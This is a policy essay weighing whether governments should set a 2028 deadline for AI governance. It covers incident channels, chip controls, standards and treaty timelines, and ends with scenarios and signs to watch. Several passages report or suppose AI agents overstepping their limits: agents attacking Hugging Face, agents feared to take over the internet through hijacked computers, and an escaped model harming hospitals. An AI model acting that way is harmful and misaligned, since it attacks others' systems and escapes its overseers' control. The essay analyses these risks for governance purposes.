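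Less than four weeks before the campaign's deadline, governments have not agreed to what it asked for. The Paris Call sets no common limits on risk, and Washington and Beijing have agreed only to talk and to warn each other about incidents. The campaign allowed a little over 15 months for an agreement, while the Chemical Weapons Convention, which does have inspectors, took more than a decade to negotiate. The campaigners never said what would become impossible in January 2027, so missing the deadline wouldn't show whether they were right about how long governments had to act.

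In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that people would probably look back on 2026 as the "breakaway opportunity" for American AI. It wanted Washington to act on chip controls, distillation and adoption in time to secure a long lead by 2028. No law or treaty depends on that year; the company chose it because it expects AI to transform economies and the balance of power by then.

The Commerce Department's November restrictions on chips in foreign data centres partly meet one of Anthropic's requests. But the US has not pulled far ahead in models, and the best Chinese open-weight model was still only about three months behind in December. A shortage of chips in China this year would mostly affect the models it trains in 2027 and 2028, so it is too early to judge the policy. Anthropic also warns against calling the competition a "race", because there is no finish line. That is in some tension with the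 idea that a single year could settle so much.

Anthropic's chief executive has since argued for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons: AI has been improving much faster since about the summer because it now helps to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, or by some time between March and September 2027, an equally badly behaved but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

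Amodei proposes that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has begun the first step. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably, but the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) suggested legislation with "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, but still rejected a complete stop. No government has adopted such a limit.

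Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. He also wants American labs to stay ahead of Chinese ones, but their lead is only about three to seven months, so they would lose it if they slowed down by a year on their own. For him to get both, either the lead would first have to grow to the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's paper, or Chinese labs would have to slow down too.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the newest deadline on 23 November 2026, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados. He asked governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, and called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier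 systems and common ways to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

It is far too early to say whether governments will meet this deadline, but the early signs are unpromising. The summit's own declaration, the Bridgetown Call to Action, instead urged more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to do nearly all the persuading. The United States, home to most frontier labs, has repeatedly rejected global governance of AI.

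### Reasons to hurry

The general argument for acting early is older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can change its course cheaply but doesn't know what needs changing. By the time the harm is obvious, so many factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission in the 1900s that thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

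People who want a deadline for AI stress that change becomes expensive later, while those who would rather wait point out how little anyone knows at the start. Collingridge himself advised people to stop relying on forecasts and to prefer decisions that are easy to correct.

Some parts of AI are already becoming hard to change. The Model Context Protocol, released by one company, became the usual way to connect models to tools in about a year. A government that wanted a different design would now have to persuade thousands of developers to switch. Laws also become harder to change once companies have invested in complying with them.

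The speed of AI progress makes this worse. In November 2026 the evaluator METR reported that AI "time horizons" were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An ISO standard commonly takes three years, long enough at this rate for ten doublings, or a roughly thousandfold increase. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. Seven more doublings, by about the end of 2028, would raise that to nearly 3,500 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. The trend may not last that long, and METR's tasks are mostly in software, but even at half that pace AI would advance much faster than most legislatures can respond.

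New abilities can also arrive suddenly. Anthropic reports that the makers of Firefox used its Mythos Preview model to fix more security bugs in one month of 2026 than they had fixed in all of 2025. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

Supporters of a deadline also argue that the United States should bargain while it is ahead in model capability, because it will get worse terms if China catches up. This argument is weaker because it is not clear that the lead is shrinking.

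Anthropic, however, argues that the US lead can still grow, which would be a reason to tighten chip controls now and bargain later. China, by contrast, should settle soon if it expects to fall further behind and wait if it expects to catch up. So if both governments agree about which of them is gaining, that one has a reason to delay an agreement.

### Reasons to wait

A rule written early can regulate the wrong thing. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the text had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during negotiations. A month after the law took effect, OpenAI released a model that got much of its ability from computing for longer while it answered, which the law's threshold for training compute doesn't count. A commentary in Lawfare argues that many American bills also treat AI as a static technology and may define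 it in ways that miss future models.

Methods for verifying compliance are also immature. Nobody has shown that inspectors could reliably tell whether a foreign data centre was training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers. Amodei's embedded evaluators, like bank supervisors, might solve part of the problem inside companies that invite them in, but it is hard to imagine Beijing or Washington giving the other's inspectors the same access as an employee. Inspectors would also have little published evidence to start from. Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of last year.

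Writing rules quickly tends to favour companies that are already ahead, because they have a draft ready when legislators need one. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself when Amodei's own company is winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A smaller rival, or China, could read that as a promise to preserve the current ranking.

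Xin Qiang of Fudan University argued that AI governance should not "lock in existing technological advantages", according to Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. Chen writes for a state-run newspaper, and China has an obvious interest in making this argument, but anyone proposing a rule that needs Chinese consent has to answer it.

A deadline can also speed up the race it is supposed to manage. If American officials say that the country ahead in 2028 will write the rules, Beijing has a strong reason to spend more before then. When President Trump was asked in September whether the industry should slow down, he replied that whoever wins the AI race "wins", according to Chen.

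Earlier warnings that time to act was running out have a poor record. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading labs carried on. Amodei now thinks a pause would have "made little sense" then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous agents. The essay compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

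In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, warned that the Chinese Communist Party could set the norms for AI if the United States didn't. He wanted legislation within months. Congress still hasn't passed a law on frontier AI, but other countries have shown little interest in copying China's domestic rules.

Two false alarms don't prove much, and some of the loss from delay may be hard to see. In early 2023, a pact among a few American companies would have covered nearly every frontier model. Today it would also have to include several Chinese companies, and it still couldn't bind people who had already downloaded model weights.

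*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) questions whether progress in AI models should set the timetable. Kapoor and his colleagues expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations can change will matter more. A hospital, for example, can't reorganise itself every 3.6 months. They want governments to reform institutions and build resilience (society's ability to withstand harm) because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI spreads slowly in high-stakes uses.

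Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research, since expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents wrote in their first tests. This doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei's account of AI speeding up its own development, because a computer can check the results of a lot of that work.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right that organisations adopt AI slowly, governments have more time to write rules for hiring software or medical AI than METR's figures suggest. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't depend on anyone adopting them. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, though they object to making the status quo a goal.

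### A calculation of when to act

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a rule written now has a 50% chance of being right, while one written in a few years has an 80% chance because governments will have learned more. If governments wait, there is a probability c that they lose the opportunity to write a rule and end up with none. A right rule is worth 1, and a wrong rule or no rule is worth 0.

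Acting now is worth 0.5, and waiting is worth 0.8 × (1 − c), where c is the chance of closure. Acting now is therefore better if c exceeds 37.5%.

Now suppose that if the early rule turns out to be wrong, there is a 50% chance that governments replace it with one as good as the later rule would have been. Acting now is then worth:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7

Waiting is still worth 0.8 × (1 − c), where c is the chance of closure, so acting now is better if c is above 12.5%. Even if governments could make the replacement only while the window stayed open, the threshold would still be only about 17%.

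| What happens to a wrong early rule | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Act now if the chance of closure exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays | 0.5 | 0.8 × (1 − c) | 37.5% |
| 50% chance of replacement | 0.7 | 0.8 × (1 − c) | 12.5% |
| 75% chance of replacement | 0.8 | 0.8 × (1 − c) | 0% |
| It stays and does harm | 0.25 | 0.7 × (1 − c) | About 64% |

In the last row, a wrong rule does half as much harm as a right one does good, no matter when governments write it. People who warn that the chance to set rules will soon pass rarely estimate how likely that is. The table suggests that they could often persuade sceptics by making the rule easier to change, as Collingridge advised. For example, the Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold without a new law.

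If rules are easy to revise, opponents can weaken good ones. The EU postponed its high-risk requirements before they took effect. The calculation omits both this risk and any harm to people that an earlier rule would have prevented.

### Which rules a 2028 date suits

The case for a near-term deadline is strongest for incident reporting. Governments already have incidents to report. A bad reporting form does little damage and officials can replace it in weeks, so starting now makes sense even if governments could still act later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the website ChinaTechNews, likens the new American-Chinese channel to the nuclear hotline. Washington and Moscow agreed on that hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. It began with teleprinters, and the two governments later added satellite links and fax machines without renegotiating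 its purpose.

A communication channel is useful only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. The countries could start with a narrow definition of an incident and practise with minor cases. This does not need to wait until the end of 2028.

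A 2028 deadline also makes sense for chip controls, though their purpose is narrower than setting global rules. The Commerce Department can issue a control within months and withdraw it just as fast, as it did with the Biden administration's licensing scheme. Anyone who wants to preserve the American lead in compute has reason to act early, because Washington can't recall chips it has let China buy, and the chips sold in 2026 and 2027 will help train the models of 2028. Anthropic adds that Chinese chipmakers lack the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, so American controls are still effective.

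Chip controls are only partly reversible, however. Washington can lift them, but the Chinese factories they encouraged would remain. The controls would also bring less benefit if Kapoor and colleagues are right that capable models will remain widely available. And a longer American lead wouldn't by itself make other countries adopt American rules.

Whether technical standards need a near-term deadline depends on whether the products have to work together. Standards for connecting AI agents, and for proving which person or company an agent acts for, could soon become hard to replace, so it is reasonable to agree on a first version before 2028, which engineers should be able to change. The Model Context Protocol, for example, had four dated versions by the end of 2025, and two programs agree on which one to use when they connect. A committee that tried to write a complete standard before anyone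 used it would risk repeating the failure of OSI.

Safety tests don't have to match across countries, so there is little sign that governments will soon lose the chance to agree on them. Detailed tests also become outdated quickly. Guterres's proposal could start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Governments could plausibly agree by 2028 on what companies should test for and how often to revise the tests, but a deadline for finalizing the tests themselves would probably do more harm than good.

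The evidence doesn't support a 2028 deadline for treaty limits on what companies may build. Such limits are hard to agree on and hard to change, and a badly chosen one could block useful research while missing the real danger, as in the last row of the table. To justify them now, supporters would need good evidence that the opportunity to agree on them is likely to disappear. An imminent risk of catastrophe might count, and Amodei thinks there is one, but a treaty that nobody can verify wouldn't do much to prevent it.

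Treaties can be easy to revise. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required rich countries only to halve their use of the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Within five years governments had strengthened this to a complete phase-out, partly because the treaty lets its members tighten existing limits without ratifying them again. But inspectors had a much easier job than they would with AI, because only a few companies made the chemicals.

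Requiring developers to show that their systems are safe would reduce the burden on inspectors. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, says developers should have to demonstrate, by thorough testing or mathematical proof, that their systems won't cross a red line. Nobody can yet prove this mathematically for a frontier model, and testing can miss behaviour that appears only after release.

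Governments could still set a 2028 deadline for working out what they can verify. In 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva to study how to detect nuclear tests. The 1963 treaty that followed banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because the two sides couldn't agree on how to check for tests there.

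## How the competition could unfold by the end of 2028

Many of the dates that matter before the end of 2028 are already fixed. President Trump's term runs until 20 January 2029, so his administration will make American policy throughout the period unless Congress forces a change.

### The calendar for 2027 and 2028

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect; a new UN secretary-general takes office |
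| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards due from the six companies in the White House Accord |
| 1 March 2027 | Russia's rules on "sovereign" and "national" AI models take effect |
| First half of 2027 (estimate) | WAICO's founding agreement enters into force |
| 2027, New York | Second UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
| 2027, Geneva | Switzerland hosts the next AI summit in the series that New Delhi hosted in 2026 |
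| 2 August 2027 | EU duties extend to general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 |
| September 2027 to September 2028 | The UN General Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact, its 2024 agreement on digital cooperation |
| 23 November 2027 | Guterres's one-year target for a global framework on AI risks |
| 2 December 2027 | EU rules start for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | EU rules start for high-risk AI inside regulated products |
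| 2028 | The ITU's standards assembly, last held in 2024, sets its next four-year programme |
| 7 November 2028 | US presidential election |
| End of 2028 | The Geneva experts' mandate on autonomous weapons ends; ISO/IEC 42001 is due for its five-year review |

American companies have promised to have standards in place by January. The standards concern controls that should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post. The companies could keep this promise without publishing the standards.

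WAICO needs three ratifications and probably has two. China has ratified the agreement, and Russia's government then accepted it in a decision published on 18 November, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). Other organisations that China sponsored started quickly. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank's founding agreement took effect six months after governments signed it in 2015, and a mediation body in Hong Kong opened less than five months after its signing ceremony in 2025. WAICO will therefore probably exist legally by the middle of 2027. China's foreign ministry gave no date for the first meeting of WAICO's Council when it welcomed China's ratification, but the World AI Conference in Shanghai, usually held in July, would be an obvious occasion.

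### What governments and standards bodies can finish in time

An ISO standard commonly takes about three years from proposal to publication, so a proposal accepted today would produce a standard around the end of 2029. ISO also has 24-month and 18-month schedules, which would bring publication forward to the end or middle of 2028 if nothing went wrong. The last two votes alone take 20 weeks. A committee can save much more time if somebody submits a finished standard, because ISO can skip the early drafting stages and send it to the national bodies for a vote. This favours countries and companies that already have detailed texts.

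Work outside ISO can move faster. China published a draft of its mandatory labelling standard in September 2024, and the final version took effect a year later. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models took a little over nine months to write. A national standard or voluntary code started in 2027 could easily be in use by the end of 2028.

Treaties are slower. The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life outside national waters, opened for signature on 20 September 2023 and entered into force on 17 January 2026, according to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*. Its members then had up to a year to hold their first conference, and the United States and Russia had still not ratified it (Changeur, in *NGO OceanCare welcomes entry into force of High Seas Treaty*).

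| Treaty | Ratifications needed | From signature to entry into force | Latest signing date to be in force by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank | 10, with half the capital | 6 months | June 2028 |
| Landmine ban | 40 | 15 months | September 2027 |
| High Seas Treaty | 60 | 28 months | August 2026 |
| World Intellectual Property Organization | 10 from one existing union and 7 from another | 33 months | March 2026 |
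| Chemical Weapons Convention | 65 | 51 months | September 2024 |

The last column assumes that a new treaty would move at the same pace as the old one. The table also gives too favorable a picture of treaties, because it includes only ones that took effect. It leaves out the nuclear test ban, for example, which opened for signature in 1996 and still isn't in force.

Governments also have to write a treaty's text before it can take effect. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights took about 25 months to negotiate. A global AI treaty negotiated at that speed, starting today, would still be a draft at the end of 2028, so one is very unlikely to be in force by then.

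Two governments can act much faster if they don't need their legislatures' approval. American and Soviet officials first met in October 1971 to discuss how to stop their warships and aircraft from colliding. They signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972, and it took effect the same day.

### Anthropic's scenarios and the position in December 2026

American models currently lead Chinese models by roughly three to seven months, which looks like the scenario Anthropic wants to avoid. For the other scenario to happen, the lead would have to grow to 12 to 24 months during 2028.

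Suppose the lead is now five months, so that the best Chinese model matches an American one from July 2026. For the United States to be 12 months ahead in December 2028, the best Chinese model at that point would have to match an American one from December 2027. Chinese labs would then have covered 17 months of American progress in 24 months:

required Chinese pace = (24 − future lead + present lead) ÷ 24 = (24 − 12 + 5) ÷ 24 = 71%

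For a 24-month lead, the figure falls to 5 ÷ 24, or 21%. Chinese labs would have to slow noticeably for the lead to reach Anthropic's lower figure, and nearly stop for it to reach the higher one. Epoch AI's record since 2023 includes a gap of more than 12 months, but none close to 24.

The measured gap grows between Chinese releases and shrinks with each one, so an average over a year would test either scenario better than a single reading. But even an average couldn't predict the effect of tighter controls, because it doesn't isolate how much American chips and models help Chinese labs.

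Anthropic itself says that model capability is only one of four "fronts". The others are adoption at home, distribution abroad and resilience, meaning political stability while AI changes the economy. Distribution in December 2026 looks like neither of Anthropic's scenarios. Developers download many Chinese models, but Huawei makes too few chips to supply data centres around the world on the scale of the second scenario. No comparably good measure exists of how far companies and armed forces in each country have adopted AI, even though Anthropic thinks China could win on adoption with slightly worse models.

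American policy is mixed too. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close the gap that lets Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad, but the bill had not passed the Senate when Anthropic published its paper in May. The Commerce Department moved to restrict such rentals in November, although it had agreed in January to consider licences for some chip sales to China.

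### Published forecasts and scenario studies

The most relevant recent survey is Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. It collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026 and covers expectations as far ahead as 2035. Respondents rated their expectations for AI governance from 0 to 100, where a high score means that all major countries follow common, enforced rules. The median was 29, and more than 80% of respondents chose a number below 50.

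The median of 29 describes how coherent the respondents expect governance to be, not a 29% chance of common rules. Two people could easily choose the same number while imagining different worlds. Still, the median shows that few respondents expect anyone to write rules for the whole world, even seven years after the 2028 deadline.

They disagreed much more about technology. About 46% expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier models in 2035, while 54% expected dozens, and few chose the middle. Age explains some of the split, since 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or older.

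The survey is a weak guide to what the world's experts think. The Council recruited respondents from its own members and partner institutes, and 84% of those who gave a location were based in North America. Only 39% rated their technical knowledge of AI at four or five out of five. The survey also closed before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, governments founded WAICO, and Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel.

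Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) described four scenarios in *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?*, published in November 2023 by RAND, an American research institute. The scenarios differ in who controls AI: American companies, the US government, Chinese organisations after a surprise breakthrough, or an international consortium of governments and companies. The researchers discussed them with technologists, policymakers and scholars, but did not say how many people they consulted and gave no probabilities.

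American companies are still in control, as in the first scenario, although the US government showed in June 2026 that it could take a model offline. The experts thought China was very unlikely to produce a major new advance but might be better at putting existing AI to use, and that distinction still seems reasonable. RAND's claim that AI lacks the chokepoints of nuclear technology has held up less well, because advanced chips have turned out to be at least a partial chokepoint.

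The Brussels think tank CFG used a more systematic method for the scenarios it finished in April 2025. Its researchers started with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, which have 512 possible combinations of answers. They discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy and grouped the rest into about ten types of future. One question was whether the leading American developer would be less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, which is the case by current estimates. Another was whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, would agree on binding limits on developing the most powerful models, which they have not done.

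CFG does not present its scenarios as predictions, and the number of scenarios that share an outcome does not indicate how likely that outcome is. For example, the researchers left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse because they thought misuse was more useful to plan for, not because they thought it was more likely.

None of these studies estimates the chance of any particular set of rules by the end of 2028, so there is no good basis for assigning percentages to the four paths below. Each is a possibility that depends on certain conditions.

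### A US-led group adopts common frontier standards

This path would begin with the six companies' January standards. The US government would publish them, or its own framework for testing models, in enough detail for others to use. CAISI and its partner bodies in nine other governments would turn the text into shared tests. Allied governments would then require the tests in contracts or law, and the Commerce Department might add them to its export packages or chip licences.

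All of this could happen by the end of 2028, because it needs neither a treaty nor a new ISO standard. The United States also chairs the G7 in 2027 and could promote the tests there. The first step looks hardest, because the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

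Allies would also need some confidence that Washington won't suddenly cut off the models they have agreed to test. Many governments might join for access to chips and do little about safety.

### EU law remains the model while American rules stay voluntary

For this to happen, Europe's standards bodies would have to finish the main technical standards in 2027, and the EU would have to start applying its rules for high-risk AI that December without another delay. Companies would build compliance systems and find it cheaper to reuse some of them elsewhere than to build separate ones. Other governments would copy the rules, including the expensive parts, and begin to enforce them.

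The Commission also needs to show that it can enforce its rules on American labs. It opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, against Elon Musk's X, in December 2023 and fined the company in December 2025. If AI Act cases against OpenAI and Anthropic open this winter and take as long, the decisions will come around the end of 2028, with any appeals after that.

By the end of 2028, the EU's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will have applied for 13 months, and its rules for AI inside products for five months. Other governments will have had little time to learn whether the rules work. The EU could still have the most influential AI law, but mostly because ministries elsewhere keep borrowing its categories, as Vietnam did.

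### Two sets of standards harden around American and Chinese technology

Countries can currently run Chinese models on American chips, so separating the two would take several changes. Tighter American controls might push Chinese labs to design their models for Huawei's chips and software. Huawei would then need to make enough chips to export. The American government, the Chinese government or both would also have to make customers choose between the two countries' technology. For example, an American licence could ban Chinese models from data centres with Nvidia chips, or Chinese loans could require Chinese equipment and specifications.

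A complete worldwide split is unlikely by 2028 because Huawei's output is limited, but a partial one could appear sooner. Southeast Asia is a good place to look for early signs because the United States and China are increasingly seeking AI partners there, according to CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026). SESEC thinks it is still unclear whether WAICO will lead its members to adopt Chinese-led standards in practice.

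Russia is an example of how a national law could help divide the market. Under a law that its lower house passed in July, a model counts as "sovereign" only if a Russian company develops it and controls it throughout its life, while a "national" model may include foreign open-source components (Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026)). The government can require sensitive sectors to use only these two kinds. A Russian company could therefore build a national model on Alibaba's Qwen but not on a closed American model. Existing systems are exempt until September 2032 if their data stay in Russia, so even a government that wants technological independence expects the change to take years.

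### Washington and Beijing agree on a narrow common floor

The US and China have already agreed on a channel for AI incidents. They would next have to define an incident, name the officials who would answer alerts, and hold a drill. After a few real alerts, they might add short lists of things neither side will do or allow, such as using AI to help anyone make biological weapons. Other countries could then copy the definitions.

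The Incidents at Sea Agreement suggests that rivals can write the first part within months. The agreement worked partly because both navies wanted to avoid collisions and could see when a ship came too close. An AI lab can hide an incident more easily. The channel would also have to stay open during disputes over chips and Taiwan, and China has stopped answering military calls during past ones.

Of the four paths, this one is closest to completion, at least for incidents. It would also change the least, because a floor of this kind would leave each country free to decide almost everything else about AI. Still, Brandt and Segal's respondents chose an agreement between the US and China more often than any other event as the most likely trigger for a binding agreement among many countries.

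### Which paths can coexist

The common floor could exist alongside any of the other outcomes. American and Soviet warships, for example, followed the same rules for avoiding collisions while their governments led opposing alliances.

A US-led group and an influential EU law could also coexist, because a lab can run one set of tests and submit the results to both CAISI and the AI Office. They would conflict if Washington used tariffs to stop the EU from enforcing its law, or if the EU required something that American law forbade.

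The world could even end up with two sets of standards, one of them from the US-led group. That depends on how the group treats outsiders. A Chinese lab could follow its standards if they cover only how to test a model, but if members have to exclude Chinese technology, countries such as Indonesia and Brazil would find it much harder to keep working with both sides.

### How an accident or a change in the gap could alter the path

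More than 70% of Brandt and Segal's respondents thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and only 9% expected it to have a minimal effect. The response to Chernobyl partly supports their view. After the reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September, and it took effect in October. They could act this quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already issued voluntary guidelines on notification and the convention needed only three countries' consent to take effect. But it required governments only to report accidents, not to run safer reactors, and a separate convention on reactor safety did not take effect until 1996.

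After an AI accident by 2028, governments could quickly agree on reporting if they had a draft ready, but limits on development would probably take much longer. The attack on Hugging Face was a small test of this. Within four months, American companies had signed the Accord, Trump and Xi had agreed on the incident channel, and six countries had signed the Paris Call. None of these created a binding rule, and Washington and Beijing had already agreed before the attack to hold their dialogue.

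The effect would also depend on who caused the accident and who suffered. An escaped model that damaged hospitals in both countries would strengthen the case for shared minimum rules. If hackers used a Chinese open-weight model to shut down an American power grid, Washington would be more likely to ban Chinese models and press its allies to do the same. An outright conflict between the two countries would be worse for shared rules, and 53% of the survey's respondents expected such a conflict to fragment governance.

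If the American lead in capability grew past a year, more countries might want American models and accept the tests that came with them. But they would also be more exposed if Washington withdrew access, which would make running a weaker model on their own machines more attractive. Beijing might seek limits on AI development because it was falling behind, or refuse them because they would preserve the American lead.

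If a Chinese lab took the lead, American officials could no longer argue that the leader should write the rules, and they might become more interested in a treaty. They might equally tighten chip controls and push American labs to move faster. Chinese companies would have more reason to keep their best models closed, and countries that had relied on free Chinese weights would lose some bargaining power. These changes would affect the EU's rules less, because companies from both countries would still have to obey them to sell in Europe.

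### Signs to watch

Laws or existing timetables fix some of the dates below. The others are judgements about when each sign would have to appear for the rest of its path to plausibly happen by the end of 2028.

| Path | Observable sign | Should appear by |
|---|---|---|
| US-led group | Washington publishes its testing framework or the companies' minimum standards | June 2027 |
| US-led group | At least three allied governments agree to accept the same frontier tests | December 2027 |
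| US-led group | One of them requires those tests in a law or public contract | September 2028 |
| EU law as the model | The Commission opens a formal case against an American lab | January 2027 |
| EU law as the model | The high-risk rules start on time, with the main technical standards ready | 2 December 2027 |
| EU law as the model | A country outside the EU imposes a substantial fine under a similar law | December 2028 |
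| Two sets of standards | Huawei delivers AI chips abroad in the tens of thousands | December 2027 |
| Two sets of standards | A leading Chinese lab trains its best model entirely on Chinese chips | June 2028 |
| Two sets of standards | A licence, loan or law forces a third country to give up one side's AI technology | September 2028 |
| Common floor | Washington and Beijing publish a shared definition of an AI incident | June 2027 |
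| Common floor | Both governments confirm a drill or a real alert | December 2027 |
| Common floor | They jointly name at least one prohibited use of AI, with a way to raise violations | November 2028 |
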